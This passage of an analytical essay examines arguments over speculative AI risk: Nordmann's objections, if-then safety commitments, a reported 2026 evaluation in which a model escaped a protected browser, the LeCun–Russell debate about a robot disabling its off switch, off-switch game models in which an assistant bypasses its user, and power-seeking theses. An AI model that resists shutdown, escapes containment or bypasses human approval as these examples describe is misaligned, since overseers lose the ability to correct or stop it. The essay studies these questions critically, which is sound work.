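Nordmann is right that uncertainty doesn't make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserves consideration, which requires much less than even odds. "There will be no human-level AI by 2050" is also a prediction, and it needs evidence like any other. Nordmann thinks that people who want society to act should have to make their case first. This is a sensible rule for deciding how to spend public money, but it has no bearing on how likely the outcome is.

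His example about machines and the criminal law also looks less remote than it did in 2007. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which AI agents taking a test of their hacking ability compromised another organisation's systems. The question of who is responsible for a machine's actions therefore no longer depends on an imagined future, though the incident doesn't show that courts should punish machines. People who had thought about the question earlier did not obviously waste their time.

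### Is ethical attention too scarce?

Nordmann also objects that ethical concern is scarce, and people waste it on futures that aren't credible. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) note, for example, that ethicists were discussing what would happen to privacy once brain implants could read thoughts. Meanwhile, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even their personalities.

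Nordmann and Rip were responding to a book on nanotechnology whose editors had argued that its scenarios are so disruptive that they deserve consideration even if they are remote. On that view, raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip reply that this leaves out the opportunity cost, the value of whatever else people could have done with the same time and money.

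The objection assumes that ethicists would have studied deep-brain stimulation if they hadn't been busy with mind-reading, but Nordmann and Rip don't establish this. The total amount of attention isn't fixed. Nordmann and Rip describe how the ethics of nanotechnology grew in six years from a shortage of serious publications to a dedicated journal and more than 100 papers and reports. Excitement about the grand visions may have caused some of that growth. The objection has more force when applied to a single committee or regulator, whose time is limited.

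### Are the questions unintelligible?

Nordmann's last and most ambitious objection is that we can't coherently imagine ourselves as something other than what we are, so we can't judge whether radically enhanced humans would be better off. He thinks we can't even say whether humanity would improve if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. To make the question manageable, enthusiasts for enhancement treat a person as a technical system and ask whether each function could be stronger or faster. But this leaves out the person's history, purposes and society, which are what make a life go well.

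This may be a fair criticism of some claims about enhancement, although people seem able to judge some large changes in advance, such as losing their memory. It has little bearing on the claim that AI could kill everyone, because people can understand that claim, and see why everyone's death would be bad, without adopting the standpoint of a transformed being. The objection does apply to proposals that humans should welcome intelligent machines as their successors, since it is hard to say by whose standards the machines' future would be an improvement.

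Nordmann accepts far-fetched scenarios as thought experiments. Philosophers don't have to believe in an evil demon who deceives our senses to learn from imagining one. He objects when people present such a scenario as foresight. He also thinks that even an implausible vision deserves scrutiny if it underlies research that somebody is funding now. Companies are spending heavily on more capable AI, partly because of such visions, so by his own test the visions are a proper subject for ethics.

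### When an unlikely outcome deserves preparation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, even if it is not happening now or is not the most likely thing to happen. A very unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

This is an argument from expected cost, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability of a disaster if nobody prepares, L the loss it would cause, r the fraction of the probability that preparation would remove, and c the cost of preparing. Preparation is worth its cost if

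p × r × L > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost £50 billion and has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Spending £10 million on preparation would halve that probability. The expected saving is 0.001 × 0.5 × £50 billion, or £25 million, so the preparation is worth it, even though there is a 99.9% chance that the disaster would not have happened without it. Similarly, a homeowner can have good reason to buy insurance without predicting a fire.

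By this argument, someone can therefore act on a conditional without predicting that its consequent will happen. In the example, the 1 in 1,000 probability might come from a 1% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, setting aside other causes. A person with those beliefs doesn't expect a disaster but still has good reason to prepare for one.

But the argument does need at least a rough probability, because "there might be a disaster" is true whether or not preparation is worth the money. With these numbers, preparation breaks even when p is 1 in 2,500. If p were 1 in 10,000, the expected saving would be £2.5 million, less than the £10 million cost of preparing.

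Nordmann and Rip's point about opportunity cost fits into the same calculation. If £10 million spent on a present problem would prevent £40 million of harm, a government that can afford only one of the two should spend the money on the present problem. So Roache's reply shows that remoteness alone isn't a reason to dismiss a speculative risk, but it doesn't show that any particular one deserves attention.

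### When the opposite might happen too

The calculation goes wrong when L is enormous and nobody can estimate p. If L includes the lives of all future generations, for example, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any expense, but the same reasoning also supports doing the opposite.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson worked on this problem, also with nanotechnology in mind. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) defines a "mere possibility argument" as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have certain consequences. In the negative form, A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so we shouldn't do A. The positive form concludes that we should do A because B would be good.

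Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is loaded, but he should still put it down. An obvious explanation is that pulling the trigger gains him nothing important, so there is no possible benefit to weigh against the possible harm.

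Most decisions aren't like that. Hansson considers someone who wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the right organ, because the devices might prove toxic years later. But the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. People can invent such possibilities without limit, because causes have unpredictable effects. Almost anything we do could set off a social conflict that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing.

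Hansson proposes two tests for sorting these arguments. In the test of alternative effects, you look for an opposite result of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, someone might oppose insect-sized flying robots because armies could use them to attack. A defender could reply that states could also use them to gather intelligence, and that reliable intelligence may help prevent wars. In the test of alternative causes, you check whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Critics had warned that nanotechnology would divide people who have it from people who don't, but any useful technology could do this, so it is a poor reason to single out nanotechnology.

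The tests apply readily to AI. One can answer "AI might wipe us out, so we should stop" with "AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise wipe us out, so we should hurry." If nobody knows anything more about either possibility, the arguments cancel each other out. Hansson notes that a contrary possibility of equal weight removes the original reason but doesn't prove the opposite conclusion.

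To get further, somebody has to show that one possibility is more plausible than the other. In another of Hansson's examples, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that newspapers say the same of eggs, meat and milk. His friend replaces the "can" with a probability, answering that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking, and adds that the dangers of those foods are much less certain.

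Few risks from advanced AI come with statistics like that, but there are other ways to break the tie. For instance, a good argument that a superintelligence with most goals would resist human control gives a specific reason to expect harm, whereas a fantasy about some technology causing a war does not. On its own, though, such an argument raises only the probability of harm given that somebody builds the system.

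### The objection applied to AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's objection to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. They asked which unstated assumptions make scenarios of uncontrollable AI look plausible. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 items. After they removed 45 duplicates and everything that didn't focus on the subject, 81 papers remained. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a common coding sheet.

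They found that many of the papers present AI as a rival to humans. Quite a few link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar mental state, and tend to assume that machines will acquire it. Dates and probabilities are common. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061, and one argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. But almost none of the 81 papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on.

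That last finding is the most damaging, because it concerns the present conditions that Nordmann wanted people to examine. A paper that derives a catastrophe from the existence of a superintelligence, without explaining what it would take to build one, has not established its antecedent. The criticism about consciousness is narrower, because it applies only to papers that rely on consciousness, and an argument about what a system does usually doesn't depend on it.

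Bareis and colleagues also distrust the probability estimates, because they think a calculated probability makes a guess look objective and gives its author the standing of an expert. False precision is a real danger, but a reader who wants to know whether a catastrophe will happen eventually has to ask for a probability. It would be unfair to blame writers both for ignoring likelihood and for estimating it. A better complaint is that a particular estimate is poorly supported, and the review gives some examples, such as critics who question whether computing hardware can keep improving at its past rate.

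The review's conclusion goes further than its evidence. Bareis and colleagues write that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. They show that many academic papers argue badly for such futures, but a badly argued claim can still be true. Their sample also leaves out books, essays and company reports, although they cite an earlier review which found that publications without peer review dominate this debate. They acknowledge that their databases don't cover every publication or, apparently, every scientific view. The search took place in September 2024, so it can't reflect what later systems have done.

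The review extends the criticism to SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made companies responsible for reducing the risk of catastrophe from models "not yet known to exist". It treats this requirement as alarmism. But a legislature can regulate models that don't exist yet without predicting that they will, just as a town with no skyscrapers can have building regulations for them.

Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, shares many of Nordmann's worries but argues that he understands anticipation too narrowly, as preparing on the basis of knowledge about what may come. People also imagine futures to explore alternatives or to question the assumptions behind a promise, and neither purpose requires a forecast.

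### Commitments that begin with "if"

Some AI companies have adopted conditional policies known as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the early development of the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has capability X, protective measures Y must be in place. If the measures aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or stops developing it, until they are.

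In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical, biological or similar weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. The model has the capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. If it does, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

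People can accept the commitment without predicting that X will arrive. Those who think X is imminent will expect strong protections soon, while those who think it is very far off or will never happen will expect to pay for little more than regular tests. The commitment avoids Nordmann's foreshortening because the demanding part of the "then" applies only once there is evidence for the "if". It also partly addresses the worry about scarce resources, since a developer whose models never come close to X can spend most of its money on other things.

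Developers then need a way to find out whether X is true. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a weapon, some with a model and some without, which is obviously out of the question. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but these are slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, developers mostly relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology, that are meant to be easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these tests probably can't do the real task, provided that the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. A good score doesn't show that X is true, because the model may still be unable to coach anyone. Some companies therefore act when tests suggest that a model is getting close to that ability.

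Carrying out the policy also involves uncertainty, even though the policy itself doesn't need a prediction. Good security can take years to build, and a company that waits until a model has X may be too late, so it has to estimate when X will arrive. Karnofsky accepts that it will probably never be possible to rule X out completely, and that today's commitments may address the wrong risks. He also doubts that such commitments suit harms that build up through many small incidents.

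People may also reinterpret a condition once it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. According to the post, AI models have now met this condition or come close, so companies should pause. Nobody made that commitment, so no company has broken it, and it is easy to choose a condition after learning that it is true. Still, anyone who would have accepted the condition in 2020 but rejects it now should be able to explain why.

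### How the commitments stand in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI reached one of its conditions, the Critical level, which is the highest level of dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased model, went from a possibility to a finding in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra does meet it, making Astra the first model it has placed at this level.

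A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included test material, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary account.

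This is good evidence for an "if" clause about capability, though it comes from the company that built the model. It doesn't show that a disaster will follow. OpenAI describes two routes to serious harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and the safeguards would have to fail on either route.

OpenAI did slow down, pausing some training for two weeks and holding back a large training run until 28 August. It cited both the hacking incident and the evidence about Astra, so the slowdown can't be credited to the commitment alone. OpenAI then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.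 Other safeguards are supposed to catch what Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI wrote the condition, decided that Astra met it and judged whether its own response was sufficient. The Carnegie Endowment paper argued in 2024 that such commitments would eventually need qualified outside auditors and legal backing, because voluntary promises were unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large profits.

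Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to commit in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development if it lacked the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had already suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for cases where a developer outside the system was close to building more capable models. Such a clause adds a condition about competitors to the promise "if a model has capability X and the safeguards aren't ready, we will pause", so showing that a model is dangerous is no longer enough to establish that its developer will stop.

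## The coffee-fetching robot and its off switch

In September 2019, researchers argued on Facebook about whether a robot sent for coffee would disable its off switch. On 26 September, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans have a survival instinct because they evolved, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador thought their intelligence could serve whatever goals people set. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers replied. Ben Pace collected their comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

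LeCun and Zador made unconditional claims on the most important points. They asked why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answered, "It wouldn't." They also predicted that even in the worst case, robots "will remain under our command". Their evidence came mainly from animals. For example, orangutans are intelligent but largely solitary, and seeking dominance seems linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. This is a reasonable case that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, but a machine might still have a reason to stay switched on to achieve some other goal.

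A commenter named Elliot Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with its goal, "unless we do something special to counteract this". This is a claim about what happens by default, and Olds didn't specify what would count as "something special".

### Russell's example

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported Olds with an example set in a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The solution is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total reward.

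In Russell's example, the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell gave no numbers, so let the coffee be worth 1 and p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee.

- If the robot disables the human, it certainly delivers the coffee, so it expects a reward of 1.
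- If it leaves the human alone, it expects 1 − p.

Disabling the human is therefore optimal for any p above 0. If p is one in a million, the robot is choosing between 1 and 0.999999, and it still presses the button, because only coffee has value in the model. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to do this.

Russell was right about the model. In an earlier Vanity Fair article, he had complained that LeCun kept saying there was no reason for machines to have a self-preservation instinct. If LeCun meant that a machine can't have a reason to avoid shutdown unless somebody builds one in, the model is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim.

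But Russell went much further in the same article, saying that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that if you threaten it on its way to get coffee, "it's going to kill you". The example supports neither statement. A robot whose only goal is to be off by noon has no reason to stay on after that. And a robot's reason to preserve itself can be outweighed by other reasons, which the coffee robot lacks only because Russell didn't include any in the example.

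### Penalties and retaliation

LeCun replied that developers could easily prevent such behaviour with "simple terms in the objective". Suppose they subtract a penalty c from the robot's reward if it disables the human. Disabling the human now yields 1 − c and leaving him alone still yields 1 − p, so disabling him is optimal only if p is greater than c. If the chance of shutdown, p, is 1% and the penalty is half the reward for fetching the coffee, the robot leaves the human alone.

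Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and might also build robots whose only purpose is to protect humans from other robots. Suppose a robot disables the human, and let q be the probability that retaliation then stops it from delivering the coffee. Disabling the human yields 1 − q, so it is optimal only if p is greater than q. Zador concluded that killing all humans would be the optimal strategy in almost no scenarios.

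Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Strictly speaking, he was right, because Zador had changed the model. But Zador's model is no less legitimate than Russell's. The important question is which model is closer to the machines people will build, and we can't answer it with arithmetic.

The reassuring versions have hidden conditions too. LeCun's point that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee assumes a single errand. Suppose instead that a robot has to deliver one coffee a day for 1,000 days, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a human switches it off permanently. If it leaves the humans alone, it can expect to deliver about 632 coffees. If it can disable them all on the first day, it delivers 1,000. A penalty of ten coffees for disabling humans would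 easily outweigh the thousandth of a coffee the robot gains by doing so on a single errand, but not the 368 it gains on the longer job.

The risk of retaliation isn't fixed either, since it presumably falls as a robot gets better at hiding or defending itself. Zador considered an omnipotent robot and argued that it would have countless alternatives to killing people, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that we also want to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador's point therefore does much more to weaken the claim that the robot would kill people than the claim that it would prevent shutdown.

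### Cars without brakes

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will cause deaths. "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" he asked. He thought the argument mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them moronic objectives without safeguards.

So LeCun accepted the conditional and rejected its antecedent. This is a good way to answer a conditional argument, and it shifted the debate to the right question. But the fact that leaving out safeguards would be stupid doesn't show that nobody will do it. LeCun needed his own prediction that developers will install safeguards and that the safeguards will work.

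LeCun gave several reasons to believe this. People can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas they can influence other humans only through education and laws. Developers could also make part of the objective trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave. If all that failed, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine designed solely to neutralise it "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources. That last claim is very strong, and his only support for it was that specialised machines always beat general ones. The second machine could also have a badly designed objective.

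His own examples also show that safeguards can arrive late. He noted that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. People could fix those problems because the accidents left plenty of survivors. Richard Mallah, another participant, said AI developers might leave something out because there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective, and because they face strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

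Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated much of the discussion, worried that a single person might release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. This matters because LeCun asked why "we" would leave out the brakes, as if there were only one developer. If 100 developers each had an independent 1% chance of leaving out an essential safeguard (the numbers are invented), there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would leave it out.

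Russell's robot also differs from a car in that it can gain by disabling its off switch, since anything that might stop it lowers its expected reward. Its designer therefore has to build an off switch that keeps working even when the robot would get more reward without it.

### Were the objectives already wrong?

Russell's best reply was evidence that part of the antecedent was already true. When the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why people would build machines that weren't aligned with human values, Russell answered that they do it all the time. One of his examples was social media software that selects content to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said that this supported his point, because Facebook had changed the objective after putting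 the wrong one into a system that reached billions of people.

This is good evidence that competent developers sometimes give powerful systems bad objectives, but not that they can't correct them, since Facebook changed the objective. LeCun called the story unremarkable for that reason. He suggested that the real disagreement might be about the risk of accidentally producing systems with badly designed, "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives and enough power to threaten humanity.

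That antecedent is much more precise than "people build machines without brakes", and Russell's example helps explain the "somehow". A machine that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from changing it, because the changed machine would pursue something else. But it can act on this reason only if it can foresee the change and do something about it. LeCun objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. He wrote that until someone had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels".

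This was a fair challenge in 2019, but it is weaker now that companies run AI agents that choose their own steps in long tasks. Besides autonomy, though, LeCun's antecedent requires that the objective is bad, that people can't change it and that the system is powerful enough to threaten humanity.

LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied with the example of climate change. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, yet many people regard climate change as an existential threat or close to one. If they are right, it is a counterexample to LeCun's claim.

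Bengio summed up the dispute as a question of whether people can deal with misaligned values. He thought success was a reasonable expectation but not a certainty. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success (his own figure), while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. If he was right, the two sides could agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives. But Bengio attributed a more cautious view to LeCun and Zador than they had expressed. They had written in their article that robots will remain under our command, without allowing for even a small chance of failure.

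The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) presented the dispute as "will AI rise up and murder us all?" It likened Russell's robot to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that it said will "eventually turn the whole world into a paperclip factory". This restated a conditional example as a prediction. The article ended by asking how much effort to spend on a problem that, by many expert estimates, has a "very-close-to-zero chance" of occurring, but it cited none of those estimates.

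### Turner's verdict

Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about when seeking power is optimal, later described the debate as very confused. He criticised the claim under the article's title that AI never needed to evolve, "so it didn't develop the survival instinct". This inference denies the antecedent, because even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that nothing else can. The article itself makes only the weaker claim that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", which leaves open whether they could get one in some other way. Turner did think the article raised at least one good question: if people choose an AI's objective, why would that objective have to reward seeking power?

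He mainly objected that the participants should have debated a probability. In his view, they should have fixed the environment and stated how likely they thought each possible objective was. They could then have asked how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek power in training.

In the coffee example, suppose the chance of shutdown is 1%, and you think there is a 90% chance that developers include a penalty of half a coffee and a 10% chance that they include none. Then there is a 10% chance that disabling the human is optimal. Russell and LeCun could both accept this calculation, and their actual disagreement was about the 10%. A real robot could be even less likely to disable the human, because trained systems don't always find the optimal policy.

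### A robot that waits for permission

Russell concluded from his example that developers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, not that robots will kill people. He had already worked on an alternative with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot in their model tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

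Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that fetching coffee is worth 1 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −2, perhaps because a doctor has told him to avoid caffeine. The human knows which value is correct and makes the right decision.

- If the robot acts immediately, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits, the human lets it continue when he wants coffee and switches it off when he doesn't, so it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

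In Russell's coffee example, the probability of shutdown, p, is the same whether or not anyone wants coffee, so the robot can learn nothing from the human's decision to switch it off. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human to decide. He presses the switch because the robot's action would be bad for him, so letting him decide prevents a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

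Thorstad makes a similar point with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but if told to drop it, he would rather drop it. Likewise, a machine may prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when asked. Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could have terrible consequences, especially if the person asking can convey how worried they are. This evidence gives the machine a reason to stop only if it cares about those consequences or about what people want.

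### When the robot stops waiting

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's judgement. If the robot is certain that the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches it off by mistake 5% of the time, acting immediately yields 1 and waiting yields 0.95, so the robot bypasses him. This is Russell's original example with p equal to 0.05. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a human's preferences from what the human communicates. The robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human is less rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

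Uncertainty doesn't always protect the switch either. The earlier robot was 80% confident that the human wants coffee. If he makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever decision is right, waiting yields 0.8 − 1.2e, which beats acting immediately only if e is below one third. A robot that is 98% confident waits only if e is below about 4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more realistic model, where people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

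Sometimes a robot is right not to wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the off-switch problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be too uncertain to be useful.

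Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether he presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what he wants from that source and then decide for itself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning at all, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

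The robot may also know something the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The code suits either the old version or the new one, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

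| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a rational user on version 1.0 refuses, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. A user on version 2.0 agrees. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant and user have identical payoffs.

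This example shows that a well-intentioned assistant may not defer to a human, even a rational one. The assistant isn't dangerous here, because the user benefits when it acts alone. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

The conclusion of the off-switch game is as conditional as that of the coffee example. A machine will not disable its off switch if it is uncertain enough about what people want, treats their decisions as evidence of what they want, and deals with people who judge well enough. Anyone who cites the game to predict that future AI systems will accept shutdown has to show that developers will build machines of this kind.

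### What a simple model leaves out

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) try to work out what a model would have to contain for us to learn anything from it about human extinction. They begin with an example in which Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it gets there. A model can simplify a great deal and still test Bob's argument, but it has to let the Moon move, because a rocket hitting a stationary Moon is no evidence that Bob is wrong.

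They apply this reasoning to the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme, but take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. In the argument they examine, people can't specify their values perfectly, a machine with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take the world apart for resources, and humans need that world to survive. Restricting the machine's actions fails, under this argument, because a powerful enough machine finds ways around the restrictions.

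Each step requires something of the model. The model can't include things that matter to people, such as happiness or harm, as basic ingredients, as it would if it gave the machine one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm". The machine must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The machine must also have at least one way around restrictions, such as manipulating other agents or copying itself. Finally, the model's designers must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

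Russell's coffee example is a simple Markov decision process, which people can solve exactly, but its simplicity counts against treating it as evidence about extinction. "Switch off the human" is a basic action in it, nothing can be dismantled for resources, and the worst outcome is one disabled human. These limitations don't count against Russell's narrower point that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a survival instinct. The off-switch game is limited in the same way, so it can't show that humanity is safe either.

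Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets them all might be too complex to analyse rigorously. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis is true. They conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

That conclusion is tentative, and they allow that researchers might be able to split the problem into smaller questions that manageable models can answer. They also note that their hypothesis implies actual extinction only if machines can become arbitrarily good at pursuing goals, which may be impossible in practice.

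## From "power would help" to "agents will seek power"

The worry behind Russell's coffee robot extends well beyond one machine with one goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. This is a claim about what happens by default, so anyone who quotes Omohundro as predicting that AI systems will hoard resources has left out his exception for systems whose designers prevented it.

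Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. His thesis is that some things, such as survival, resources and better technology, would increase an agent's chances of success for a wide range of situations and final goals (goals that an agent pursues for their own sake), "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Much of the later dispute is about whether the claim about what would help agents supports the claim about what they will do.

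Later writers added power to the list. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so AIs with problematic objectives will have incentives to seek it "by default". Even the claim about what would help an agent achieve its goals may need more work. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

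### Three claims of increasing strength

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks an argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Goal Realization:** several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
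- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of a means to an end while Goal Pursuit is false of it. Thorstad does pursue money in other ways, since he hopes to receive his salary, but very few people who want a salary also want to rule the world. Goal Pursuit can therefore be true while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false.

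Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of the people who live there.

An agent can also decline to seek something useful because the drawbacks of pursuing it outweigh the benefits. Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time to him and he would probably fail. Similarly, if a superintelligent agent only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay the milk.

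Gallow notes that the phrase "will be incentivised" hides this gap. It can mean that an agent would benefit from having something, or that it would be rational for the agent to go and get it. Only the second helps to predict behaviour, but the first is easier to show.

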